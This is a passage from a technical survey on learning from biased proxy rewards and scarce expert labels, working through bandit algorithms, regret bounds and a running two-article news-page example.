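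Dwell time on the two-article page meets the conditions. It divides visits into two groups, and the editors' preference is the same within each. It also leads the site to show both articles, so the range of articles shown includes the editors' choice. One expert label from each group is enough to find the best policy, because the losses the editors assign never vary. The adapter keeps A for ordinary visits and replaces B with A late in the evening, which removes the entire regret of 0.06.

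The proxy can even be wrong every time. Suppose the editors preferred the report on half of visits and the quiz on the other half, and dwell time always favoured the article they didn't prefer. If articles were chosen at random, the correlation between proxy and truth would be −1, and following the proxy would be the worst possible policy. The adapter could correct this just by swapping the two answers.

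Grouping errors do lasting harm because more expert labels would not fix them unless the site also retrained the encoder. If the editors wanted the quiz for some late-evening visitors and the report for others, but dwell time was the same for all of them, the adapter could not separate the two groups. Zhu and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable for student doctors but not for crowd workers without medical training. Designers could use this to help choose whose feedback to collect.

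Proxy data could greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed. With proxy data, the number of labels in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee grows as (C/ε)ᴰ, ignoring smaller factors, where ε is the error the designer will accept and C depends mainly on how smooth the functions are. Without proxy data, the exponent is D′, the number of coordinates in a general-purpose description of the context, which may be far larger than D. If C/ε were 10 in both cases, lowering the exponent from 50 to 3 would reduce this factor from 10⁵⁰ to 1,000.

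These figures show how many labels would be enough, but a good method might need far fewer even without the proxy. The calculation also assumes that the first stage has recovered the encoder and decoder perfectly. The preprint has no experiments. The poster's worked example is easy because the proxy is a less confident version of the expert and already ranks the answers correctly.

### What an audited sample can reveal

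Of these quantities, r is the easiest to estimate, because it is a single number describing one known policy. If the two-article site chose articles at random and had expert labels for 400 of the articles it showed, its estimate of r would have a standard error of about 0.04. The site could estimate the standard deviation of the true reward from the same sample. It can calculate χ² from the two policies' probabilities without any labels. Liu and colleagues leave r as a setting instead of estimating it, and a designer who wants more caution chooses a lower value.

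The estimate of r can be badly wrong if the proxy's errors are rare and large. In the bug example, a random sample of 400 labelled candidates has a 67% chance of containing no bugged scores. The correlation in such a sample is exactly 1, so the formula subtracts nothing and predicts a true gain of 3.4 standard deviations from the policy that outputs only bugged candidates.

Δ is harder to estimate because it depends on the policy for which the proxy is most misleading, and on π*, which the designer does not know. A sample large enough to measure the true excess cost of every policy would also identify the best one, so the designer would no longer need the proxy. Δ is easier to estimate if the proxy and the expert almost always agree, because the differences between them then vary little. A lower bound on Δ is also easier to establish, since it requires only two policies. Zhang and colleagues'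 algorithms require neither α nor Δ, which appear only in the analysis.

A proxy is hackable if it clearly misorders even one pair of policies, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that such a pair nearly always exists. The share of misordered pairs is more useful to estimate, but it depends on which policies the designer compares.

Zhu and colleagues' conditions are partly testable. Proxy data alone can indicate how many coordinates are needed to describe the proxy's answers, and expert labels can reveal answers outside the proxy's range. The grouping condition fails if two contexts have the same proxy answer but different expert answers. Finding no such pair in a sample does not prove that the condition holds. For example, if the editors preferred the report on all ten late-evening visits in a random sample, they could still prefer the quiz on up to 26% of late-evening visits, at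 95% confidence.

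## What can be guaranteed from a fixed set of expert labels and a stream of user feedback?

A site with a fixed set of expert labels has to decide how far to trust its users, and those labels rarely determine Δ precisely enough to decide this in advance. Zhang and colleagues propose Algorithm 2, which tries several degrees of trust and keeps the one that does best on expert labels it has set aside. They also prove an upper bound on its expert regret, Rˢ. As before, lower costs are better and K is the number of actions.

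### The algorithm, step by step

Algorithm 2 divides the nᵇ interactions into epochs that end after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so each epoch from the second onwards is as long as all the earlier ones together. A million interactions make E = 20 epochs. The algorithm also splits the expert labels into E + 1 equal slices, one for training and one for each epoch's validation. With 1,000 labels and 20 epochs, each slice has about 48 labels.

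Each epoch then has four steps:

1. On each visit, the algorithm follows its current policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the K actions at random. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) describes this rule, known as ε-greedy. In the first epoch every choice is random.
2. It observes the user cost of the chosen action and converts it into a cost estimate for all K actions.
3. At the end of the epoch, it takes each weight λ from a list Λ and finds the policy that minimises λ × (average estimated user cost so far) + (1 − λ) × (average expert cost on the training slice). A weight of 0 uses only the experts, and a weight of 1 only the users.
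4. It calculates each of these policies' average expert cost on the epoch's validation slice, and follows the best one during the next epoch.

The algorithm needs a fresh validation slice each time because its choices influence the data it collects. The weight it chooses after epoch 5 determines which articles the site shows in epoch 6, and so affects every later policy. If the algorithm tested those policies on the slice that helped produce them, they could look better than they are.

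Step 4 compares whole policies because a designer who checks only the correlation across individual cases could approve a harmful proxy. In the simulations in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), the proxy could be positively correlated with the truth across cases while the actions with the best average proxy scores had the worst average true outcomes. This could happen on a news page if people spend longer on articles they value, but also spend longer on quizzes whether or not they value them. With 3 to 20 actions, the policy that maximised the proxy scored 50% below random choice on the true outcome.

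### Estimating the cost of actions not taken

Step 2 uses inverse propensity scoring, which *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The algorithm divides the observed cost by the probability with which it chose that action, and records a cost of zero for every other action:

ĉ(a) = cᵇ(a) / p(a) if a was the chosen action, and 0 otherwise

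Suppose the two-article page currently shows the quiz by default late in the evening and explores with ε = 0.1, so it shows the report on 5% of late-evening visits. The report's dwell cost there is 0.5, so the algorithm records 0.5/0.05 = 10 on one visit in twenty and 0 on the other nineteen. These values average to 0.5, the correct cost. *Taming the Monster* (2014) calls the result a fictitious reward vector because no single entry is realistic, although the averages are unbiased.

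The drawback is high variance. With ten actions and ε = 0.05, an action other than the current policy's choice is taken with probability 0.005, so a single estimate can be as high as 200. In general, the variance can reach K/ε.

### Averages instead of sums

Zhang and colleagues' other algorithm, for the setting where users define the true costs, adds up the costs from each source instead of averaging them. On the two-article page, it would eventually choose the wrong policy for every λ above zero. Showing the quiz late in the evening costs 0.06 more per visit than the best policy by the editors' standard, and 0.06 less by dwell time. With 1,000 expert labels and λ = 0.5, these differences cancel out after 1,000 visits, and from then on the algorithm chooses the quiz policy. With λ = 0.01, the switch comes at 99,000 visits.

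Zhu and colleagues point out the same problem in training language models on preferences. A model trained on a few expert preferences pooled with many proxy ones ends up close to the proxy policy.

With averages, the comparison between the two policies is 0.06 × (1 − λ) against 0.06 × λ regardless of the number of visits, so any weight λ below 0.5 keeps the report. More visits make the average dwell cost more precise but don't increase its influence.

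### The guarantee

Suppose that user costs are (α, Δ)-similar to expert costs and that the policy class Π is finite. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Rˢ/nᵇ ≤ ε + 3√(ln(8|Π|/δ) / nᵇ) + √(2(E + 1) ln(8E|Λ|/δ) / nˢ) + min over λ in Λ of (2/nᵇ) Σₜ [λΔ + 2Wₜ(λ)] / [(1 − λ) + λα]

Here Wₜ(λ) is the sampling error of the weighted average cost after t interactions. With L = ln(8E|Π|/δ),

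Wₜ(λ) = 2√([λ²K/(tε) + (1 − λ)²(E + 1)/nˢ] × L) + [λK/(tε) + (1 − λ)(E + 1)/nˢ] × L

The table gives the size of each term for a million interactions, ten actions, ε = 0.05, eight weights, δ = 0.05 and a class of a million policies. It assumes that users and experts agree exactly, so α = 1 and Δ = 0.

| Term | Source of the loss | 1,000 expert labels | 100,000 expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Random exploration | 0.05 | 0.05 |
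| Second | Chance differences between the actual visits and the average visit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Third | Choosing λ from a small validation slice | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| Fourth | Learning a policy with the best λ | 1.3 | 0.55 |

The proof begins with the fourth term. A concentration inequality, applied to every policy in Π at once, shows that each policy's weighted average cost in the data is probably within Wₜ of its expected value. The algorithm picks the policy with the lowest such average, so that policy's expected weighted cost is at most 2Wₜ above that of the truly best policy, π*.

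This weighted excess has two parts, λ times the excess user cost and (1 − λ) times the excess expert cost. By the definition of (α, Δ)-similarity, the excess user cost is at least α times the excess expert cost, minus Δ. Substituting this in gives

[(1 − λ) + λα] × (excess expert cost) − λΔ ≤ 2Wₜ

and rearranging it gives the fraction in the theorem. The factor of 2 in front of the sum is there because the policy used in an epoch has learned from as few as half of the interactions that have occurred by the epoch's end.

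The third term comes from the validation slices. Each slice has nˢ/(E + 1) labels and is used to rank only |Λ| policies, so the size of Π doesn't affect this term. The rest of the proof adds at most ε per visit for exploration and accounts for randomness in which visitors arrive.

### What a million interactions are worth

When the sources agree, Zhang and colleagues prove that the right choice of λ makes the fourth term shrink, up to logarithmic factors, as if the learner had

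nˢ + nᵇε/K

expert labels. A million interactions with ε = 0.05 and ten actions are therefore worth about 5,000 labels, or one label for every 200 interactions. A site that started with 1,000 labels would have the equivalent of 6,000. The weight that achieves this is 5/6, the users' share of that total.

The exchange rate follows from the variance of the cost estimates, which can be 200 times that of an expert label. Exploring more often improves the rate, but each random choice may harm a visitor. A noisy proxy lowers the rate even if it is unbiased. When λ = 1, the error in the bound is then 2Wₜ/α, so each interaction is worth α² times as much as it would be without the noise. With the randomly swapped dwell costs, where α is 0.6, a million interactions would be worth about 1,800 labels.

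This exchange rate is cautious. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* found that a learner with no deliberate exploration did very well on many datasets, although the formula assigns its data no value. A better estimator could also improve the rate. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* recommends "doubly robust" estimates, which use a model to predict the loss of every action and apply inverse propensity scoring only to the model's errors. If those errors had a typical size of 0.3, they would contribute at most 0.09 × 200 = 18 to the variance.

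### The price of choosing the weight

Regret per visit can't exceed 1, and with 1,000 labels the term for choosing λ alone is 0.65, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With 100,000 labels that term falls to 0.065, but the four terms still add up to about 0.68, even though the sources agree perfectly.

A learner that ignored the user feedback would have a better guarantee in both cases. The standard bound for choosing the best of |Π| policies on nˢ labels is √(2 ln(2|Π|/δ)/nˢ), which is 0.19 for 1,000 labels and 0.019 for 100,000. The guarantee with feedback is weaker partly because the proof uses loose constants and partly because splitting the labels leaves only one in 21 for training.

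Theorem 2 is more useful when the policy class is large, because the expert-only bound grows with the size of Π and the third term doesn't. In this example, the third term is smaller than the expert-only bound once there are more than about 10⁹¹ policies. That is not many by the standards of machine learning, since a model with ten adjustable 32-bit numbers has about 10⁹⁶ possible settings. A long stream of accurate user feedback could then narrow the policies down to eight, and the experts would only have to choose among those.

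The algorithm may also do well despite its weak guarantee. Suppose the two-article page has 1,000 expert labels and uses ε = 0.05. The editors' labels have no noise in that example, so a slice of 48 ranks the policies correctly if it includes at least one late-evening visit, which is almost certain. The only lasting loss is from exploration, at 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 per visit, compared with 0.06 for a site that follows dwell time. The task would be harder if the editors could only accept or reject an article, and rejected the report 20% of the time and the quiz 50% of the time. A slice of 48 would then favour the wrong late-evening article about one time in ten.

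Because of this splitting, more user feedback makes the third term worse. A billion interactions need 30 epochs and therefore 31 slices, which raises the term from 0.65 to 0.81 for 1,000 labels. A site could avoid this if it stopped updating its policy once its estimates of user cost were precise enough.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm needs to split the labels. A counting argument suggests that it could at least split them less. Twenty successive choices among eight weights have about 8²⁰ possible outcomes, so a single validation set, reused in every epoch, would have to be reliable for roughly that many policies. But the third term depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is about 42. If half of the 1,000 labels went to validation, the third term would be about 0.43, and the algorithm could train on 500 labels instead of 48.

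### The limit with unlimited user feedback

As interactions accumulate, the users' part of the sampling error Wₜ disappears. If w is the sampling error from the expert training slice alone, the fraction in the fourth term becomes

[λΔ + 2(1 − λ)w] / [(1 − λ) + λα]

The top and the bottom both change linearly with λ, so the fraction is lowest at one of the two ends. At λ = 1 it equals Δ/α, the loss from trusting a biased proxy. At λ = 0 it equals 2w, the loss from learning from a few expert labels alone. The guarantee can't fall below the smaller of the two, whatever the amount of user feedback. (The theorem doubles both figures, but the doubling is needed only for sampling error, so the limit from bias is really Δ/α.)

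A different algorithm could not escape this kind of limit in general. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simpler problem, in which a learner has n fully labelled examples from the true source and m from a proxy that is (1, Δ)-similar to it. For any learner, there is a case where the expected regret is at least

(1/16) × min(√(d/m) + 4Δ, √(d/n))

where d, the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of the policy class. (They state the result with 8Δ, but their proof gives 4Δ.) With unlimited proxy data, this is the smaller of Δ/4 and √(d/n)/16. If d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, for example, the lower bound stays at 0.0025 until the learner has more than 6,250 true labels. User feedback covers only the chosen action, so it would not make the problem any easier.

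*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary classification, using a different measure of the gap. If the learner knows how the two sources are related, the best achievable rate is about the same as if it ignored one of them. The paper also shows that a learner can decide which kind of data to buy, at nearly the lowest possible cost, without knowing or estimating the gap. This becomes harder when the learner must also choose the model's complexity. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) describes situations where no method can perform as well as one that knows the distributions, and where the difference in performance can be arbitrarily large.

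These results concern the worst case and rates, so they don't rule out a benefit from mixing the sources. On the two-article page, a mixture with λ = 0.3 has no regret even though Δ/α is 0.12. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) found that adding data from another source can substantially reduce error on the original task, provided the weight is close to optimal. This can happen even when the added data are unrelated to the task, which they attribute to Stein's paradox, the result that pulling several noisy estimates towards an arbitrary point can reduce their total error.

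Jain and colleagues also found that a simple scaling law approximately predicts the error of a mixture, and that a designer can use it to choose the weight. This might reduce the number of validation labels Algorithm 2 needs. But the law would have to be fitted to expert costs, and they derived it for ordinary training data, not for feedback produced by the learner's own choices.

Zhu and colleagues' adapter avoids the Δ/α limit when the proxy groups contexts correctly. Otherwise, only more expert labels can reduce the remaining error.

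### Experiments with the roles reversed

Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on 524 classification datasets, but only in the opposite setting, where user feedback is the truth and expert labels are the imperfect proxy. They did not test Algorithm 2.

The algorithm they did test, ARRoW-CB, also tries several weights, but it chooses among them by how well each has done on the user costs seen so far. It needs no validation slices because user costs are the true costs in that setting and keep arriving. The researchers simulated user feedback by revealing only whether the chosen label was right. They gave the learner between 0.5% and 4% of each dataset as expert examples, in ten versions. One version had accurate labels, and the other nine replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the labels with a random label, the next label in the list, or the most common label.

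ARRoW-CB with eight weights had the best results overall and was the only method at or near the top in every kind of condition. When the expert labels were accurate, a policy trained on them alone did better because it lost nothing to exploration. When every expert label was wrong, ignoring the labels did slightly better than using ARRoW-CB. When a quarter of the labels were shifted to the next one in the list, ARRoW-CB beat every alternative, including training on either source alone. It also did better with eight weights than with only 0 and 1, although in theory the better of those two weights gives a bound within a factor of √2 of the best possible. The researchers picked each method's learning rate in hindsight, so the absolute results are somewhat optimistic for all methods.

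The experiments are good evidence that a learner can find a suitable weight when true costs are plentiful. They also suggest that a weak bound doesn't imply poor performance. In the corresponding theorem for ARRoW-CB, the term for choosing λ is about 2 with a million interactions, ten actions, eight weights and ε = 0.05, which is more than any possible regret. That term shrinks to zero as feedback accumulates, but Algorithm 2 has to choose λ from a fixed number of labels, and the experiments don't show how well it would do that.

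### Later results

The closest real test of the translation example predates Algorithm 2. Kreutzer and colleagues trained eBay's translation system on logged user feedback and judged it partly by standard measures of translation quality. The five-star ratings were too unreliable to bring a significant improvement, but implicit feedback from users searching in another language improved the translations, both by those measures and on the search task. So user behaviour can help with an objective it doesn't directly measure, and explicit ratings aren't always the better proxy. The study learned from past logs and, unlike Algorithm 2, didn't weigh user feedback against a small expert sample.

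Better exploration could lower the first term of the bound. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents inverse gap weighting, which tries an action less often the worse it looks. Its total regret grows with the square root of the number of interactions, the best possible rate, while the usual guarantee for ε-greedy grows with the number of interactions to the power 2/3. Using inverse gap weighting in Algorithm 2 would require a new proof, because the present one relies on every action having probability at least ε/K. The part of the bound that comes from choosing λ would not change.

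Other researchers have changed the problem by letting the learner observe more true rewards. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sends each query to one of several language models and always observes the true reward of the model it chose. The proxy only fills in rewards for some of the models it did not choose. As in the ARRoW-CB setting, the learner can then discover from experience that the proxy is misleading.

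Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, come closer to the supervised ground truth setting. Their learner sees the proxy on all T rounds, can pay to see the true outcome of its chosen action on only B of them, and is judged on true outcomes. It doesn't need validation slices, because it never takes the proxy at face value. It uses the proxy to predict the true outcome, then corrects the prediction whenever it buys the truth:

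corrected outcome = prediction + (true outcome − prediction) / (probability of buying)

On rounds where it doesn't buy, it uses the prediction alone. Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the truth is 0.5 and the learner buys 10% of the time. It then records 0.7 on nine rounds in ten and 0.7 − 0.2/0.1 = −1.3 on the tenth, which averages to the correct 0.5. A poor prediction makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them, so the guarantee contains no Δ. With N policies, the regret per round is at most, up to logarithmic factors,

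√(K log N / T) + √(K log N / B)

Lee and Kosorok also prove that no learner can avoid the dependence on B in the worst case. If B stays at 1,000 while T grows, the second part never shrinks, as with Zhang and colleagues' fixed expert set. If the learner keeps requesting the true outcome on 1% of rounds, both parts fall to zero. The factor of K arises because each request reveals the outcome of one action, whereas an expert example in Algorithm 2 covers all of them.

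In a simulation with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 purchases, their method of buying outcomes selectively had much lower regret than a learner that bought the first 3,000 outcomes and stopped. The simulation favours selective buying because the proxy shows which outcomes are hardest to predict.

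## Can a proxy of unknown bias be used safely?

Most research on biased proxies studies a learner that starts with possibly misleading data and then observes the true reward of every action it takes. This is easier than having only a small expert-labelled sample, because the learner can eventually discover that the proxy is wrong. Even so, no method can guarantee that the learner will benefit from the old data without taking a risk.

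### How pooling goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a learner that treats both sources as one dataset. On the news page, suppose the publisher's true objective is dwell time and the proxy is editors' grades of both articles for 1,000 visits. The editors put the losses of A and B at 0.5 and 0.7, but the true losses are 0.5 and 0.3, so B is better.

The learner uses UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard optimistic method. For each article, it takes the average cost so far and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, 2√(ln t / n), where t is the number of visits so far and n is the number of observations of that article. It then shows the article with the lowest result. An article's allowance grows slowly while it isn't being shown, so the learner eventually tries every article again.

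With the editors' grades in the averages, B starts 0.2 behind A, and the site shows B only once its allowance exceeds A's by 0.2. If A's allowance were zero, this would take about 22,000 visits, because B's allowance, 2√(ln t / 1,000), reaches 0.2 when ln t = 10. A's allowance is above zero, so the wait is about 145,000 visits, at a loss of 0.2 each. Without the editors' grades, the same algorithm would have shown A only about 1,000 times in that period.

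The wait grows exponentially with the amount of misleading data. With 2,000 graded visits, the minimum wait rises from 22,000 to about 485 million. But if the editors had been right, pooling would have had no regret, and a learner that always ignores old data would have done worse.

### Two worlds with the same old data

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that unless a learner knows a limit on the bias, it cannot both benefit from the old data when the data are accurate and do no worse than UCB when they are misleading. Their proof compares two worlds. From here on, actions have rewards, so higher is better.

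In both worlds, A looks better than B by some gap g in the old data. In the accurate world A really is better by g, but in the misleading world B is better by at least g. The old data and A's true rewards are the same in both worlds, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot help, and the learner can tell the worlds apart only by trying B. Each trial of B adds g to the learner's regret in the accurate world. A learner with very low regret there must therefore try B rarely, which leaves it with too little evidence to recognise the misleading world.

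Suppose g is 0.1, single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and there are T = 1,000,000 rounds. A good learner that ignores the old data tries the worse action roughly 2 ln T / g² times, or about 2,800, so it loses about 280 in either world. Another learner relies on the old data and tries B only 25 times, losing 2.5 in the accurate world. The average of 25 rewards has a standard error of 0.2, which is as large as the difference between B's true averages in the two worlds. To avoid abandoning A by mistake, this learner must require strong evidence before switching to B, which 25 trials will almost never provide in the misleading world. Without that evidence, it stays with A and loses about 100,000.

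The theorem generalises this trade-off. If a learner's regret in the accurate world is below the standard rate by a factor that grows as any power of T, then its regret in some misleading world is at least about 3% of g × T, less a small term. Using the old data is therefore risky. In the numerical example, it reduces regret on average only if the misleading world has a probability below about 0.3%. A designer may have good reason to believe the probability is that low, but the reason has to come from outside the data.

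ARRoW-CB, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for the setting where users define the truth, needs no limit on the bias and did well on hundreds of datasets. Cheung and Lyu explain why this doesn't contradict their theorem. ARRoW-CB's guarantee improves on learning from scratch only when there are many policies to choose from. With K actions and no context, there are only K policies, and its bound is at least of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For two actions and a million rounds, that is about 12,600, compared with 1,400 for the usual √(KT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments show that using a proxy of unknown bias often helps, which is consistent with a theorem about the worst case.

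Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove a similar result for a learner that must find the best action with a chosen level of confidence, using as few new trials as possible. In their construction, the old data also differ between the two worlds, but the learner isn't told which set to trust. They show that if a method needs fewer trials than the standard ones when the old data are accurate, it needs more in some world where the old data are misleading.

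The version with identical old data is simpler and at least as discouraging. A learner that must be right 99% of the time whatever the bias has to get all its evidence from the new trials. If g = 0.1 and A's average is already known, a fixed-length test would need about 540 trials of B, however much old data the learner had.

### Using a limit on the bias

Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, takes an extra input V(a) for each action, which is a limit on how far the old average can be from the true one. It calculates two optimistic estimates of each action's reward:

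- The online estimate is the average of the true rewards plus an allowance for uncertainty.
- The pooled estimate is the average of all the data plus a smaller allowance for uncertainty and an allowance for bias, which is V(a) times the old data's share of the observations.

Both upper limits are very likely to be at or above the action's true average, so the smaller one is also a safe upper limit. MIN-UCB uses the smaller limit for each action and chooses the action with the highest one.

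Suppose the allowance for n observations is 4/√n, and B has 100 true rewards averaging 0.50 and 10,000 old ones averaging 0.45. The online estimate is 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90. If V is 0.1, the pooled estimate is 0.45 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.59, so the learner can stop trying B if another action reliably yields a reward of 0.7. If V is 0.5, the pooled estimate is 0.99, and MIN-UCB uses the online estimate because it is lower, as if there were no old data.

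In the guarantee, old data on an inferior action replace new trials of it. The number of trials they replace is

(number of old observations) × max(1 − ω/g, 0)², where ω = V + (old average − true average)

and g is now how much worse the action is than the best one. The table applies this to 1,000 old observations of an action with g = 0.2.

| Limit V | Old average compared with the true one | New trials replaced |
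|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 too low | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | Exactly right | 560 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 too high | 250 |
| 0.2 | Exactly right | 0 |

The direction of the bias matters because data that underrate a bad action help the learner to reject it. The last row shows that even perfectly accurate data are useless if the designer knows only that they are within 0.2 of the truth. Cheung and Lyu prove a lower bound that nearly matches this guarantee, so no algorithm could do much better.

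The limit V also has to be tight for long-running systems. When the gaps between actions can be any size, old data improve the guarantee only if V is well below √(K/T). With two actions, √(K/T) is 0.014 for 10,000 rounds and 0.0014 for a million. Over that many rounds, the true rewards give such precise estimates that a proxy with a larger possible error adds nothing.

A limit that is too low removes the protection. With a limit of zero, MIN-UCB would still take more than 20,000 rounds to return to the better action in Zhang and colleagues' example. Cheung and Lyu cite earlier work that sets such limits by cross-validation, but their theorem rules out beating UCB by tuning the limit, V, from the online rewards.

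LUCB-H, from Yang and colleagues, applies the same idea to finding the best action. It calculates pairs of lower limits as well as pairs of upper limits, and uses the tighter limit in each pair. Each round, it tries the action with the highest upper limit and its closest rival. It stops when the first action's lower limit reaches the rival's upper limit.

In one simulation, the best of five actions had a true average of 0.8 and the others 0.4. When the old data gave averages of 0.4 for the best action and 0.6 for the others, LUCB-H needed about as many trials as the same method without old data. When the old averages were 0.9 and 0.2, it needed far fewer. These data were also biased, but they exaggerated the best action's lead instead of reversing it. When only some of the inferior actions had helpful data, LUCB-H saved trials only on those actions.

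### Bias confined to some kinds of case

A single limit can be too pessimistic if the proxy is reliable in most situations. On the two-article page, the editors are right and dwell time is the proxy. The advantage of A over B is u + vL, where L is 1 for late-evening visits and 0 for others. The editors' grades give u = 0.3 and v = 0. Dwell time gives u = 0.3 and v = −0.6, so all of the bias is in v.

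Suppose an editor graded each article as the site showed it. If the learner had only a bound of 0.6 on the total bias, it could not use dwell time even on ordinary visits, because a bias of that size could reverse an advantage of 0.3. If it could assume that u was reliable and that v might be off by 0.6, it could use dwell time for the ordinary 80% of visits and the editor's grades to learn about late evenings.

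*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Its algorithm takes a separate limit on the bias for each direction (combination of features). Like MIN-UCB, it calculates an online and a pooled estimate and uses the smaller. If the old data are unbiased and leave only r of d directions poorly measured, its regret grows as √(rT) instead of √(dT), ignoring logarithms. With 100 directions, four of them poorly measured, that is a fivefold reduction.

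They also prove that a single limit on total bias cannot distinguish easy problems from hard ones. They construct three worlds with identical old data and the same limit. In one, a fixed action is always best, so a learner that always takes it has no regret. In the other two, the best action depends on whether a hidden bias is positive or negative, and every learner has substantial regret in at least one of those two.

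When the designer doesn't know the limits, a second version of the algorithm estimates them from the old data and the true rewards observed so far. This is safe because the guarantee still includes the online fallback, but the likely benefit is smaller. The estimated limit for a direction is never below the learner's uncertainty about the true rewards in that direction, so the learner can't establish that the proxy is accurate much sooner than it learns the true rewards.

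### A proxy that never ranks the actions

A proxy can help without any limit on its bias if the learner uses it only to reduce noise. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, assume that a prediction model can score every visitor, including those for whom the learner never observes a true reward. Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, estimates an action's average reward as

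average true reward − λ × (average prediction for the visitors who received the action − average prediction for everyone else scored)

Suppose 100 visitors receive an action and their true rewards average 0.50. The model predicted an average of 0.80 for them and 0.77 for 10,000 other visitors. The model's predictions are about 0.3 too high, but this error is in both averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of 0.03 suggests that the 100 visitors were slightly easier to please than usual. With λ = 1, the full difference is subtracted from 0.50, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.47.

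The algorithm sets λ from how closely predictions and true rewards vary together. If they are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the predictions have almost no influence. With enough predictions, the correction removes a share ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards for the same action. When the actions' average rewards are close, regret falls by about the same share. Ji and colleagues prove that no consistently good learner can do better in the long run if the rewards and predictions are jointly normal. They extend the regret reduction to other distributions when the learner applies each choice to a large batch of visitors.

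For each visitor, the predictions can even be the same for every action, and so give no information about which action is best. They still show which visitors are likely to respond well to any action, so the learner can separate the effect of an action from the effect of which visitors happened to receive it.

MLA-UCB avoids the impossibility result because it uses both a prediction and a true reward for the same visitor, whereas MIN-UCB's old data come without matching true rewards. However, the visitors in MLA-UCB's two averages of predictions must come from the same population. If the 10,000 other visitors were harder to please because the site had scored them in a different season, the correction would introduce a bias that more predictions would not remove.

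In one set of simulations, the learner had five actions and 1,000 rounds, and the average predictions ranked the best action last. MLA-UCB still had lower regret than UCB whenever ρ² was above 0.1 and it had at least 500 extra predictions per action. Regret fell roughly in proportion to ρ², and having more than about 1,000 extra predictions per action helped little further. Another set used real prediction models on a complicated reward function. With a linear model that predicted almost nothing (ρ² = 0.002), regret was about the same as UCB's.

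The two case studies show more modest correlations:

| Task | Source of predictions | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most accurate of three commercial language models for exam questions | Whether a free model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered the same questions correctly | 0.146 |
| Choosing which of 20 videos to recommend | A model trained on how long users watched other videos | 0.073 |

Regret fell roughly in proportion in both. At these correlations, 100 true rewards with the proxy are as informative as about 117 and 108 without it, respectively, so the learner still needs nearly as many true observations. The reward in the video study is the share of the video that a user watches, so the study shows how to increase watching more efficiently, but not whether the chosen video is better by an expert's standard.

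### When the true reward never arrives

All of these learners can recover from a misleading proxy because they observe the true reward of each action they take. In the supervised ground truth setting, the learner receives no new true rewards, so it may never correct a mistake that would otherwise have lasted 145,000 visits.

Suppose the expert labels measure the difference between articles A and B with a standard error of 0.1, and one article is truly better by 0.05. A site that follows the labels alone chooses the wrong article 31% of the time, whichever is better. If dwell time favours A, the site could instead choose B only when the labels favour it by more than 0.15. Its error rate then falls to 2% if dwell time is right but rises to 84% if dwell time is wrong, and no amount of traffic reduces the error rate in both cases.

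A limit on the bias is still useful. Late in the evening, the dwell costs are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. If the designer knew that the editors' costs were within 0.1 of these, they could choose B without any labels. But the editors' costs differ from the dwell costs by 0.3, so a designer who assumed a limit of 0.1 would show the quiz on every late-evening visit. The site would collect no labels on those visits, so it would never discover the mistake. With the correct limit of 0.3, dwell time alone cannot determine which option is better, and the site needs labels to decide.

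The designer cannot get a useful limit on the bias from those same labels. Suppose the labels place the true cost between m − e and m + e, and the dwell cost is p. The smallest limit the designer can guarantee is then |m − p| + e. The values within that distance of p always include the labels' whole range, so the limit rules out nothing that the labels had not already ruled out. The limit has to come from other evidence, such as expert grades of earlier articles, and the designer has to assume that the new articles resemble the earlier ones. Limits for separate directions carry over in the same way, and the designer can also use them to identify the cases where the site most needs labels.

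MLA-UCB's correction also carries over, as long as the site has both a proxy score and an expert grade for the same visits. The general method, called prediction-powered inference, can make n labels as precise as up to n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between score and grade. With the correlation from the language model study, 1,000 labels would be equivalent to about 1,170, and if ρ² were 0.5, to 2,000. A learner that observes true rewards gets this benefit on a growing number of observations, but a site with a fixed set of labels cannot exceed that limit by collecting more dwell data.

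## How well does a small audited sample reveal a system's true performance?

Measuring one policy's performance takes far fewer labels than finding the best policy in a large class. Suppose the two-article page follows dwell time, so it shows the report on 80% of visits and the quiz on the rest. If the editors reject the report 20% of the time and the quiz 50% of the time, as in an earlier example, the policy's true rejection rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 26%. The site doesn't know this rate and wants to estimate it.

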